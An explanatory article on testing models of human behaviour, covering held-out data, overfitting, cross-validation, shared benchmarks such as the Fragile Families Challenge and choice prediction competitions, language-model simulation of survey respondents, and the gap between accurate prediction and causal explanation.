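# Held-out data and shared benchmarks as tests for models of human behaviour

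## What it means to test a model on data it has not seen

Pollsters, economists, psychologists and market researchers all try to predict what people will say or do, but they use very different methods. An economist may write down a theory of choice and estimate its parameters, while a pollster may run a regression on age, income and party. Since about 2022, a growing number of researchers have instead put their questions to a language model and used its answers in place of people's. To learn which method predicts best, and whether any predicts well, researchers compare the predictions with real people's answers. The comparison is informative only if those answers played no part in building the model. Held-out data are human data that researchers keep away from a model while they build it and use only to score it. Scoring a model on such data is called an out-of-sample test.

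### What counts as a model

Here, a model of human behaviour is anything that takes a description of people and a situation and predicts what they will say or do. Prospect theory is one example. It holds that people feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size, and a few parameters, estimated from choices between gambles, determine how much more sharply. Other examples are a regression, which multiplies each fact about a person by a weight and adds up the results, and a random forest, a machine-learning method that pools the outputs of many small decision trees and can fit the data far more flexibly than a regression can. A language model also counts if it answers a questionnaire as a respondent would.

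Language-model simulation uses a language model's answers as stand-ins for people's answers. It usually starts from a persona, a description of a person that the researcher writes into the prompt. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conservative Black woman of 42 who lives in a metropolitan area on 150,000 to 175,000 dollars a year. The model receives this description and a headline about how few young Americans have savings, then answers as she would, from 1 to 7, how worried she is about the economy. Repeating this for every participant in a real experiment produces a simulated sample to compare with the real one. The description may add less than expected. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting participants' age,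 nationality, education and questionnaire results before transcripts from psychology experiments barely improved predictions of individual people's responses.

A digital twin is a persona built from one real person's earlier answers or interview. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which holds more than 500 responses from each of 2,058 people for building such personas. Other researchers change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on records of people's choices. Kolluri and colleagues did so with 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, the best-known model of this kind, in the 2024 preprint *Centaur*, which *Nature* published in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They added a small set of parameters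 to Meta's Llama 3.1, 0.15% of the original number, and trained them on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments.

### Overfitting

Researchers often report how well a model fits as R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the model accounts for. If y is a person's actual score, ŷ the model's prediction and ȳ the average score, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a value of 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average for everybody.

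Fitting a regression means choosing the weights that make the errors as small as possible in the sample at hand. Any sample contains chance patterns, and the weights adapt to these as well as to the real ones. Danvers, explaining the problem to social psychologists, imagines a dataset whose only tall, left-handed Frenchman happened to score five on a memory test. A model with a term for tall, left-handed Frenchmen predicts that score perfectly, but the term is useless for predicting the next such man's score. Learning the chance patterns of one dataset in this way is called overfitting. The error on the data used for fitting is the training error, and the error on new data from the same population is the test error, which is almost always larger.

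Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, compare R² in the sample used to fit a model with R² in new data. With 200 people and 5 predictors, each correlated 0.4 with the outcome, the average in-sample R² is 0.32. The true value, which one would get by knowing the best weights for the whole population, is 0.31, and the out-of-sample value is 0.30, so there is little overfitting. With 50 people and 20 predictors, each correlated only 0.1 with the outcome, the average in-sample R² is 0.45, but the true value is 0.07 and the out-of-sample value is 0.02. A researcher who reported only the in-sample figure would seem to have explained nearly half of the differences between people when the model explained almost none of them. Most of the 0.45 comes from fitting noise, since twenty columns of random numbers in a sample of 50 produce an average in-sample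 R² of 20/49, or about 0.41.

Adjusted R² corrects for the number of predictors, but it estimates the true R² of 0.07, which is more than three times what the equation fitted to those 50 people will achieve on new data.

Even 0.02 probably overstates how well that equation predicts. Out-of-sample R² can be negative, because a model can predict new people worse than the plain average does. A formula from Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, gives about −0.64 for 50 people, 20 predictors and a true value of 0.07, even with the data arranged as favourably as possible. The 0.02 therefore looks like a squared correlation between predicted and actual scores. Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the outcomes but not whether they are the right size, and overfitted predictions are typically far too spread out. For the 200-person case the same formula gives 0.29, so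 the choice of measure hardly matters there.

### Cross-validation

K-fold cross-validation gives most of the benefit of testing the fitted equation on a second sample, without the expense and time of collecting one. To apply it to the same 50 people with k set to 5, the researcher shuffles them into five groups of ten, called folds. She sets aside the first fold, estimates the weights from the other forty people, uses those weights to predict the ten she left out, and scores the predictions by their errors. She repeats this for each of the other folds, estimating the weights afresh each time. Every person is therefore predicted exactly once, with weights estimated without their data. The average of the five scores is the cross-validated estimate.

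Most researchers use between three and ten folds. Some fields habitually use as many folds as there are people, so each fold holds one person. The machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux advises against this because a single case gives a poor measure of error. He recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data.

Two mistakes can spoil the test and are hard to notice. The first is refitting the model to the new data. Yarkoni and Westfall report seeing manuscripts in which researchers had done only this but claimed to have cross-validated the model. A second fit can adapt to accidents in the new data, so the test must use the exact equation fitted to the training data. The second mistake is leakage, in which the test answers, or close traces of them, reach the model before the test. Rescaling a whole dataset to a common mean before splitting it causes some leakage, because the test cases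 help set the scale. The problem is much larger with a language model that may have been trained on the results of the experiment.

### Choosing the analysis is also fitting

A researcher can also overfit by trying several analyses, for example with and without outliers, with two versions of the outcome and with different sets of control variables, and keeping whichever looks best. Even if each analysis is a modest regression that hardly overfits, the choice among them adapts to chance features of the sample, just as the weights do. Psychologists call this p-hacking when the aim is a statistically significant result, and Yarkoni and Westfall call it procedural overfitting. They cite simulations in which a moderate amount of freedom in choosing the analysis raised the false positive rate above 60%, and a survey in which 38% of psychologists admitted deciding whether to exclude data after seeing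 how that would affect the results. Procedural overfitting is harder to correct than ordinary overfitting because few researchers record the analyses they dropped.

Cross-validation helps only if each round selects the analysis afresh from its own training folds. Picking the analysis with the best cross-validated score and then reporting that score brings back some of the bias. With plenty of data, a cleaner method is to set part of it aside, explore the rest freely, and use the part set aside for a single test at the end.

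Researchers who use language models to simulate people can adjust them to fit the data largely by changing the prompt. *General Social Agents* (2025) points out that many different prompts can reproduce the same human behaviour in a given setting, so a search through a large pool of them may keep finding prompts that fit the current data but fail on the next set. Choosing which version of a model to keep can also fit it to the data. In *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), the researchers trained a simulator on 30 items of a personality questionnaire and held back 20, but, as they acknowledge, they also used those 20 to decide which saved version of the model to use. The model's score on those items is therefore probably a little too good.

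An improvement found while selecting a model's features can disappear on new data, as it did in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built personas from records of earlier players in three kinds of economic game, and added a characteristic to a persona only if it reduced error in every comparison on the learning data. In all three games, a second characteristic passed this test. They then froze the personas and scored them against new people playing under new rules, on a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is the match expected from another human sample. The personas with two characteristics scored 59.0, 69.5 and 68.0, while those with one scored 65.5, 77.5 and 73.5. The differences may be partly noise, but the second characteristic no longer improved the scores.

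### Kinds of held-out data

A score on held-out data shows how well a model will do only on cases that differ from the training data in the way the held-out cases did. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate this with four imaginary people and a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second; two are ill and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten recordings. If the researcher splits the recordings at random, the program learns from some of one person's recordings that anyone walking at 0.4 is healthy, then is tested on that person's other recordings, and its accuracy is 100%. If she tests it only on people who are not in the training data, its accuracy falls to about 50%, which is chance. On real smartphone data, where the task was to recognise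 what 30 people were doing, splitting by recording gave an error of 2% even with only two people. Splitting by person gave an error of 27% with two people, which levelled off at around 7% with all thirty. Almost half of the published clinical studies they reviewed had split by recording.

So it matters what the researcher holds out. The options run roughly from easy to hard, and each supports a different claim.

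In the easiest test, researchers build a digital twin from most of a person's answers and have it predict the rest. Success justifies using twins to fill gaps in those same people's records, such as a question that some of a survey panel skipped, but it doesn't show that the method works for people whose answers the researchers don't have. Success can also be easy to achieve on questions that most people answer alike. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) scored personas against the same respondents' held-out answers and found that accuracy was highest on questions where people differ little and lowest for respondents with rare patterns of answers.

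A model can also be tested on new people answering questions it saw in training. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the remaining 10%. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the choices people made. Centaur averaged 0.44, against 0.56 for specialised cognitive models such as prospect theory, which means it gave a typical choice a probability of roughly 64% rather than 57%. A result like this supports using a model to extend a pilot study to the rest of the population the pilot sampled. It does not show that the model captures why people choose as they do, since a table of how often earlier participants gave each answer would also do well.

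Holding out whole people does not remove every false clue either. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Max Little, a mathematician who reviewed the Saeb paper, objected that if all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the sick ones, a program that detects age will pass the test on new people too. He would rather find the confound and fix it. Varoquaux agreed that changing the split measures a confound but does not remove it, but he argued that a method meant for new patients must be tested on new patients.

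Unseen questions are harder because a table of past answers has no entry for them, so the model has to predict people's responses from the wording of the question. Unseen experiments are usually harder still, because the situation is new as well. Kolluri and colleagues ran both tests with the same small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They scored it by Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the simulated answers would have to move along a scale from 0 to 1 to match the distribution of human answers, so lower scores are better.

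| Held out | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Uniform guess | Resampled human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New experimental conditions in known studies | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| New questions in known studies | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.086 |
| Entirely new studies | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.125 |

The last two columns are needed to interpret the others. The uniform guess is a baseline, a simple predictor that a model must beat to show that it adds anything. Before fine-tuning, the model did not beat it in any row. The resampled human data represent the human ceiling, the best score to expect given that people are inconsistent. Researchers often measure this ceiling by asking the same people twice, as Twin-2K-500 did for some tasks.

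The fine-tuned model did worse at each step down the table when judged by raw distance, but it closed about half the gap between the baseline and the ceiling on new questions and nearly two thirds of it on new studies. The order of difficulty is therefore a rule of thumb, and the training data for the two tests also differed. Success on new questions justifies using a model to predict further questions within a study that already has data. Success on new studies is more useful because it justifies forecasting an experiment before anyone runs it, as long as that experiment resembles those in the test.

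*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses the term "generalization target" for the range of tasks about which a researcher wants to make a claim. If the test tasks are not a fair sample of that range, the average score misstates performance on it. Some new experiments differ from the original ones much more than others do. Centaur still outperformed a cognitive model when a familiar task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and when a choice between two options became a choice between three. Na and colleagues found good scores under new rules for the same game, but personas built from a game about requesting money scored −68, far worse than an uninformed guess, when they were used to simulate a game about contributing to a common fund.

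The last kind of held-out data comes from a later date. A researcher who wants to forecast has to train on the past and test on what came after, and Saeb and colleagues recommend this split for predicting the future state of a patient already under observation. Forecasting is difficult because opinions and circumstances change, and a random sample of today's data cannot include next year's events. A later date can be combined with the other kinds of held-out data, for example by testing on known people next month or on new experiments next year. For language models, testing on answers given after training also ensures that those answers were not in the training data.

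Researchers cannot rank two models by their scores if the models were tested on different kinds of held-out data, even if both scores are accurate. Ranking them requires a shared benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules for comparing models. Yarkoni and Westfall would like psychology to judge far more of its models this way.

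## The case for judging every model by prediction on shared tests

Psychologists usually judge a model by how closely it fits the data they have collected, or by whether a coefficient is statistically significant and has the sign their theory predicts. Yarkoni and Westfall argue that they should instead judge it by its error on held-out data. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, recommend much the same to social scientists in general, and add that rival models should be compared on a shared benchmark wherever possible. Few researchers have worked this way. Colbaugh, Glass and Johnson (2013), in *Predictive Non-Equilibrium Social Science*, cite a count covering 1,072 papers in leading management journals between 1999 and 2006. Only 52 of them made predictive claims, and only seven contained a properly built or tested predictive model.

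### Prediction and accommodation

Since a flexible model can fit even random numbers, a good fit is weak evidence for it. Philosophers of science discuss this as the difference between accommodation and prediction. A scientist accommodates an observation if she uses it to build her theory, and predicts it if the theory agrees with it without her having used it. Karl Popper is probably the most famous defender of prediction. The economist John Maynard Keynes doubted that prediction adds anything in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, he thought that people who propose a hypothesis before testing it usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds supply the extra support, whereas a hypothesis made up to fit the data lacks them.

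Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting. They suggest that accommodation is faulty only when the scientist fails to guard against it. If they are right, a held-out test matters because it detects overfitting however the model was developed, and it adds little where overfitting is not a risk. The economist Annie Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, concedes that the test adds little for theories with only a few parameters, which economists have usually assessed in-sample. Economists need the test when they compare such a theory with a neural network, because in-sample fit overstates the network's predictive accuracy far more than the theory's.

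It may seem odd that a simple model with false assumptions can beat a more faithful one on new data. Colbaugh and colleagues give the standard derivation. Suppose an outcome is Y = f(X) + ε, where f is the true relationship and ε is noise. A researcher estimates f from a sample and uses the estimate to predict a new case. Her expected squared error is

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise term is the variation in ε, which no model can remove. Bias is the gap between f and what her method would estimate on average over many samples, and variance is how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. A flexible method usually has less bias and more variance than a rigid one, so the rigid method predicts better whenever the variance it avoids is larger than the squared bias it adds. Colbaugh and colleagues demonstrated this with 3,000 ordinary emails and 3,000 spam messages.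 Summarising each email with more components made the summary steadily more accurate, but the filter that used it classified emails best at about 25 components and got worse after that.

A researcher can also try to allow for flexibility without holding any data out. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober drew their colleagues' attention to a result of the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who had shown how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its fit to the old:

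estimated accuracy = log-likelihood of the best-fitting version − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, so a less negative number means a better fit. If a model with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −120 and a model with eight has −117, subtracting the number of parameters from each gives estimates of −122 and −125 for new data. The simpler model should therefore predict better, although it fits worse.

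Forster and Sober also noticed a way to cheat the penalty for adjustable parameters. The family of straight lines, y = a + bx, has two of them. Suppose a researcher fits it, finds that a = 1.3 and b = 0.7, and then proposes "y = 1.3 + 0.7x" as a new theory. This theory has no adjustable parameters and fits exactly as well as the family's best line, so it gets no penalty and outscores the family it came from. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* proposes comparing only models that one has some reason to consider apart from the current data. That seems right, but readers of a published paper can rarely tell which models the researchers had reason to consider beforehand. They don't need to know this if the models are tested on new data, because the line gets an error score whatever its history. It is also hard to say what the penalty should be for a language model, whose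 billions of parameters come from training on general text and not from the experiment.

### Comparing unlike models

A held-out test requires only a model's predictions. Prospect theory has a few parameters, a regression has a set of weights and a language model has a prompt, but a researcher can use each to predict the sum a person would accept in place of a gamble, then compare the predictions with people's answers. Liang describes both economics and machine learning as searching a set of possible prediction rules for the one that best fits the data. Economists begin with a small set of interpretable rules, while machine-learning researchers begin with a very large set. Researchers don't need to justify either choice in advance if they judge the resulting models on the same test.

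To be judged by prediction on a shared test, a theory must yield a number, and many don't. Hypotheses in social psychology often give only the direction of a difference between two groups and not its size, as Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) point out in *The worst of both worlds*. To score such a hypothesis by its average error, researchers must first supply the missing quantities, usually by estimating them from training data. A poor score may then come from these additions rather than the original hypothesis. This is a real problem for psychologists whose theories are mostly of this kind, but it is also part of Yarkoni and Westfall's complaint that the field has many intricate theories whose ability to predict is small or unknown.

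### The common task framework

In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho credits much of the success of machine learning to a way of organising research that the linguist Mark Liberman named the common task framework. The organisers publish a training dataset. Competitors each derive a prediction rule from it and submit the rule to a referee, who runs it on a test dataset that the competitors can't see and reports the score automatically.

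Donoho, following Liberman, traces the framework to the failure of early research on machine translation. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed the American work and concluded that researchers were impressed by fashionable theories of language when they should have been looking at the quality of the translations. His review nearly stopped the research for decades. It revived when a team at IBM, using Canadian government documents in both English and French, began to make definite progress under an early form of the framework. By the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had adopted the framework for machine translation, and the standards institute NIST kept the test data and did the scoring.

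Liberman summarizes the experience since then as showing that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit set by the task and the data, and that most progress comes from many small improvements. This is a good part of the case for sharing a test, because if each team uses its own data, the much larger differences between datasets hide a 1% improvement.

Donoho goes further and claims that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that applied the framework systematically. He may be right, but he is observing a correlation, and translation and speech recognition also had plentiful data and answers that stay correct from year to year, whereas opinions and habits change. Winning a competition also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the result. Netflix paid a million dollars to the team that best predicted its customers' film choices, but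 Donoho mentions in a footnote that the company never put the winning algorithm into service.

Hofman and colleagues show that, without a common task, the same data and model can lead to very different conclusions. They took every Twitter post from February 2015 that linked to one of the 100 most popular websites, and used a single model that predicts how widely a post will spread from how widely its author's earlier posts spread. They varied only the decisions that a researcher has to make: whether to predict the size of the spread or whether it would pass some threshold, how many unpopular posts to drop, and which measure of accuracy to report. One defensible set of choices leads to the conclusion that the predictions are extremely accurate. With another, which uses R² on the whole dataset, the model leaves 60% of the variation unexplained. If these results appeared in two separate papers,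 a reader could not tell from them whether one model was better. Differences in the question being answered are even harder to spot. Researchers who watch a post spread for an hour before forecasting its final reach do much better than those who forecast in advance, but both groups describe their work as predicting how posts spread.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the largest trial of the common task framework in sociology before language models. They used a study that had followed several thousand American families since the birth of a child around 2000, with interviews at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. When the organisers began planning, outside researchers could already use the data up to age 9, but nobody outside the study had seen the data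 for age 15. The organisers chose six outcomes from that last wave: the child's school grades and "grit", and whether the household had been evicted, had suffered material hardship, or had a main carer who was laid off or took part in job training.

Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and the six outcomes for half the families. They had to predict the outcomes for the other half. The organisers acknowledge that this is easier than forecasting, because competitors could learn from other children who had already turned 15. The organisers split the hidden half into a leaderboard portion, on which competitors could see their scores during the competition, and a holdout portion, on which nobody, including the organisers, knew the scores until the end. Competitors could use any method, and 160 teams made valid submissions.

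The organisers converted squared error on the holdout families into an R², where zero means predicting no better than the training families' average. The best submissions reached about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The baseline regression used only four predictors, chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or a close proxy, at age 9. It did only slightly worse than the best submission for each outcome, and better than many of the others.

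The teams used many different techniques but made similar predictions, closer to one another than the best of them was to the truth, so the poor scores are hard to blame on any one team. Averaging the submissions hardly improved accuracy. Every team predicted poorly for the same few families, typically those far from the average, such as children with unusually high or low grades. The result covers six self-reported outcomes in one study, and Salganik and colleagues expect predictability to vary with the outcome, the time gap and the data. Within those limits it is strong evidence, and it would have been difficult to get from separate papers.

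A simple baseline, such as the four-variable one, also helps show how much a complicated model adds. Yarkoni and Westfall describe a similar case from neuroscience, in which researchers used brain scans, genes and behaviour at age 14 to predict which of 692 adolescents would be binge drinkers at 16. They were right up to 70% of the time, against 55% by chance. But smoking at 14, which the researchers had deliberately left out, had a correlation of 0.75 with drinking at 16, so asking the adolescents about smoking could have predicted their drinking almost as well.

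### The choice prediction competitions

Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and colleagues applied the same idea to a narrower kind of behaviour, choices between gambles. For a competition in 2015, they published people's choices in 90 problems and invited other researchers to predict how often people would pick each option in 60 new ones. They generated the new problems at random from the same space of gambles and ranked the entries by mean squared error. They also published their own baseline model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). It assumes that people compare the average payoffs of two gambles and are then swayed by a few outcomes they imagine or remember. Unlike prospect theory, it has no function that distorts probabilities.

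The leading entries were variants of BEAST, perhaps partly because every entrant could build on it as the published baseline. This is a disadvantage of publishing a good baseline. In the group's next competition, in 2018, the winning entry used BEAST's predictions and other quantities from theories of choice as inputs to a machine-learning algorithm built from decision trees. The most successful entrants therefore still used psychological theory, even though the contests rewarded only accuracy.

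Erev and colleagues had earlier proposed expressing such scores as the equivalent number of observations, meaning the number of people whose average answer would predict a new answer as well as the model does. A model equivalent to 20 observations predicts as well as the average answer from a pilot study with 20 participants, and a researcher can decide whether that is enough to skip the pilot.

### Completeness

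An R² of 0.2 may mean that the models are poor or that lives are hard to predict, and the score alone cannot settle which. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give the example of an accuracy of 55%, which would be remarkable for the direction of a share price and dismal for the movement of the Earth. They propose to measure a theory by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. If E stands for the average error on new data, then

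completeness = (E of the baseline − E of the theory) / (E of the baseline − E of the best possible rule)

A theory that predicts no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that predicts as well as any rule could from the same information scores 1.

Suppose four people say what sure payment they would accept in place of a gamble whose average payoff is 10 francs, and they answer 6, 8, 8 and 10. The baseline predicts the average payoff, 10, and its mean squared error is (16 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 6. A theory that predicts 9 has an error of 3. The best single prediction is the mean answer, 8, which still has an error of 2 because the four people disagree. The theory's completeness is the share of the possible reduction in error that it achieves, (6 − 3) / (6 − 2), or 75%. If the answers were instead 2, 8, 8 and 14, the mean would still be 8, but the errors would rise to 22 for the baseline, 19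 for the theory and 18 for the best prediction. The theory's raw error would be much higher, but its completeness would be (22 − 19) / (22 − 18), still 75%, because it would capture the same share of what is predictable about the answers.

With real data nobody knows the best possible rule, so Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table. For each gamble, the table predicts the average answer in the training data. The researchers estimate all the errors by tenfold cross-validation. They applied the method to 8,906 answers that 179 students in Zurich had given about 50 gambles, and to 23,137 first moves in 486 simple two-player games with three options per player. For the games, the baseline is a random guess and the error is the share of moves predicted wrongly. The theory is a cognitive hierarchy, in which some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random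 play, and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of the simpler ones.

| Data | Theory | Baseline error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gambles | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| 50 gambles | Prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| 359 games in which no option is always worse than another | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
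| 161 games in which the theory's players miss the highest joint payoff | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
| 175 games in which one option is much the best reply to random play | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

Expected utility, the classical theory in which people weigh the usefulness of each payoff by its probability, hardly improves on the baseline. Its one parameter was estimated at 0.98, and at 1 the two are identical. Prospect theory, which has four parameters, predicts almost as well as any formula could from the same information. Predicting these gambles more accurately would require measuring something else, such as who the participants are. In a third task, people tried to make up random sequences of coin flips. The best theory for that task was only 24% complete, so a better one could improve predictions a great deal.

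Fudenberg and colleagues divided the answers at random, so every gamble in the test data was also in the training data. A completeness of 95% therefore shows that prospect theory summarizes the average answers to those 50 gambles well, not that it would do as well on new ones. The table also needs many answers to each question. In the Fragile Families data, with nearly 13,000 variables, probably no two families have the same description. In such cases researchers use a flexible algorithm to approximate the best possible rule, and if the algorithm misses a pattern, the theory looks more complete than it is. Liang lists several settings in which economic theories score as nearly complete by this method, including choices among gambles with three outcomes and average rates of cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do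 better if both cooperate than if both betray. More data for the algorithm could still change those results.

A theory could also be complete because it is flexible enough to match any pattern of answers, and Fudenberg and colleagues admit that they could not tell whether this was true of prospect theory. *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure called restrictiveness. According to *Theory as data compression* (2026), researchers generate artificial datasets from a predefined range and see how closely the theory can match them. A good theory should match real behaviour but fail to match much of the artificial data. The original measure scores a theory only at its best-fitting parameter values, so two theories with the same formula and permitted values get the same score, even if one also specifies which values are likely. *Comparing the Empirical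 Content of Economic Theories* (2026) introduces a version that takes those likelihoods into account.

### Reusing a test set

The most obvious threat to a shared test is that many people use it. Choosing the best of many candidates on the same held-out data inflates the winner's score, and Hofman and colleagues warn that the error can be very large. Suppose 100 entrants answer 400 yes-or-no test questions at random. Their scores will average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the best of them will get about 56% by luck. If the organisers publish the entries and their scores, the next entrant can do better without learning anything about people. She reverses the answers of every entry that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all the entries on each question. Her vote will be right on about 65% of those 400 questions but only about 50% of any others.

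Hiding the answers does not prevent this, because each published score reveals a little about them, and enough scores reveal a lot. A larger test set helps: with 10,000 questions, the luckiest entrant would get about 51% and the majority vote about 53%. It helps more to limit how often anyone learns a score. Where data are plentiful, Hofman and colleagues recommend choosing among models on one held-out set and using a second only once, for the final figure. The Fragile Families Challenge worked on this principle. However often entrants submitted to the leaderboard, overfitting it would not raise their scores on the separate holdout families. Even so, the organisers used the holdout data both to pick the best of 160 submissions and to report its score. Salganik and colleagues say that this makes the figure slightly too high, but that the effect is probably small in their setting.

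A holdout set used in this way can be used for only one competition, so a lasting benchmark needs a supply of new data. Surveys that return to the same people provide one, because the organisers have each wave's answers before other researchers do. But scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, as one year's questions may be easier than the next year's. The organisers can get round this by rerunning older models on the new data if they have the code, which the Fragile Families Challenge required every entrant to submit.

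### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks can decide which model wins, even when the tasks are chosen honestly. Leifeld and Cranmer (2015), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of the Temporal Exponential Random Graph Model*, compared that model with its main rival, the stochastic actor-oriented model, for predicting how social networks change. The temporal exponential random graph model treats the whole network at one time as depending on its earlier states. The stochastic actor-oriented model assumes that people get the chance to change their ties one at a time, and that each then adds a tie, drops one or does nothing. Leifeld and Cranmer simulated networks of both kinds and found that each model predicted better than the other as the data came closer to its own assumptions. A benchmark made up of only one kind of network would have produced a clear but misleading ranking.

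The games in the table above show the same thing within a single theory. The cognitive hierarchy is 68% complete on one selection of games and 97% complete on another. The full collection also contains 200 games that an algorithm designed so that the simplest version of the theory would do badly. An organiser could make the theory score well or badly by changing the mix of games.

Defenders of shared tests answer that the organisers should define the population of tasks, and a rule for sampling from it, before anybody submits a model. Erev, Plonsky and colleagues could do this because a gamble consists of a few payoffs and probabilities, so a computer can generate any number of them. The resulting ranking is fair for gambles of that kind. Opinions and social situations are much harder to sample at random because no list of them exists. A sample of published experiments would reflect the interests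 of the people who ran them. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar pressure in machine learning, where large datasets cost so much to assemble that researchers reuse existing ones, whether or not these represent the cases in which people will use the model. Fudenberg and colleagues would like to test theories on the situations that matter most in the economy, but concede that researchers may not know which those are.

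Sampling rules therefore stop people from picking tasks that suit a favoured model, but somebody still has to decide what the benchmark is for. The choice of score raises the same problem, for which Hofman and colleagues advise researchers to agree on the substantive question first and then report several measures of accuracy. Organisers could likewise publish each model's results for every type of task as well as the overall average. A pollster and an economist could then reasonably judge different models best on the same benchmark.

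## The case that accurate prediction is not enough

Many psychologists and economists want a model to predict behaviour and also explain it by identifying its causes. They agree that a good theory should predict accurately, but not that the most accurate predictor must be the best theory. A model can predict held-out data best in a fair test while giving a false account of the causes, and its users may discover this only when they try to change what people do. Much of the recent argument concerns Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained on data from psychology experiments.

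### How a false model can predict better than the true one

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from the division of expected error into noise, squared bias and variance. A researcher who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, because a biased model misstates the theory. A researcher who wants to predict cares only about the total, so she will accept more bias in return for a larger cut in variance. Shmueli works this out for an outcome that really does depend on two predictors:

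y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

The researcher can estimate this true model, or she can leave out x₂ and estimate a false one. Let σ² be the variance of the noise ε, n the number of people in her sample and r the correlation between the predictors, with both predictors scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For new people whose predictors resemble those in the sample, Shmueli's formulas then reduce to

error of the true model = σ²(1 + 2/n)

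error of the false model = σ²(1 + 1/n) + β₂²(1 − r²)

Each weight the researcher estimates adds σ²/n to the error. Leaving out x₂ removes that amount but adds a squared bias of β₂²(1 − r²), which is small if x₂ has little effect or if x₁ is a good proxy for it.

Suppose that giving to charity depends on income with a weight of 0.8 and on wealth with a weight of 0.3, that income and wealth have a correlation of 0.9, and that the noise has a variance of 1. With a sample of 20 people, the true model has an expected error of 1.100, while a false model that ignores wealth has a lower one, 1.067. The true model predicts better only once the sample reaches 59 people. With 200 people, its expected error is 1.010, compared with 1.022 for the model that ignores wealth.

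Shmueli lists noisy data, weak effects, closely related predictors and small samples as the conditions that favour the false model. Much research on human behaviour meets these conditions. A large enough dataset solves the problem in this example, but even with 200 people the two models' errors differ by only about 1%, which a modest test set could easily miss. If income and wealth always moved together exactly, the false model would predict better at any sample size.

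### The prediction-explanation fallacy

A researcher with 20 people would be right to forecast with the model that ignores wealth, but wrong to conclude that wealth has no effect on giving. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) uses the title phrase for the mistake of explaining something with a model optimised for prediction, without considering the trade-offs between prediction and explanation. Such models are often deliberately unrealistic, because bias protects them from overfitting, and others are too complicated to interpret. Del Giudice adds that models trained on the same data can predict equally well and suggest conflicting explanations. If income and wealth had equal effects on giving, one researcher could predict from income alone and another from wealth alone with about the same accuracy, and they would name different causes.

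The mistake matters most when somebody intervenes. In the charity example, the model that omits wealth gives income a weight of about 1.07 instead of 0.8, because income also stands in for the missing wealth. This does no harm as long as wealthier people also earn more. But if a government raises everyone's income without changing their wealth, the model will overestimate the rise in giving by about a third. A held-out sample of ordinary people cannot reveal this error, because income and wealth go together in that sample too.

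Daoud and Dubhashi (2020), in *Statistical modeling*, use famine as a real case in which the choice of theory decides the policy. Thomas Malthus thought that famines occur when population outgrows the food supply. Amartya Sen argued that modern famines can occur even when there is plenty of food, because people who lose their work can no longer buy it. Malthus's theory implies that governments should produce more food, while Sen's implies that they should reduce inequality. Aid agencies can use early-warning systems to decide where to send help without relying on either theory, because they only need a reliable sign that a famine is coming.

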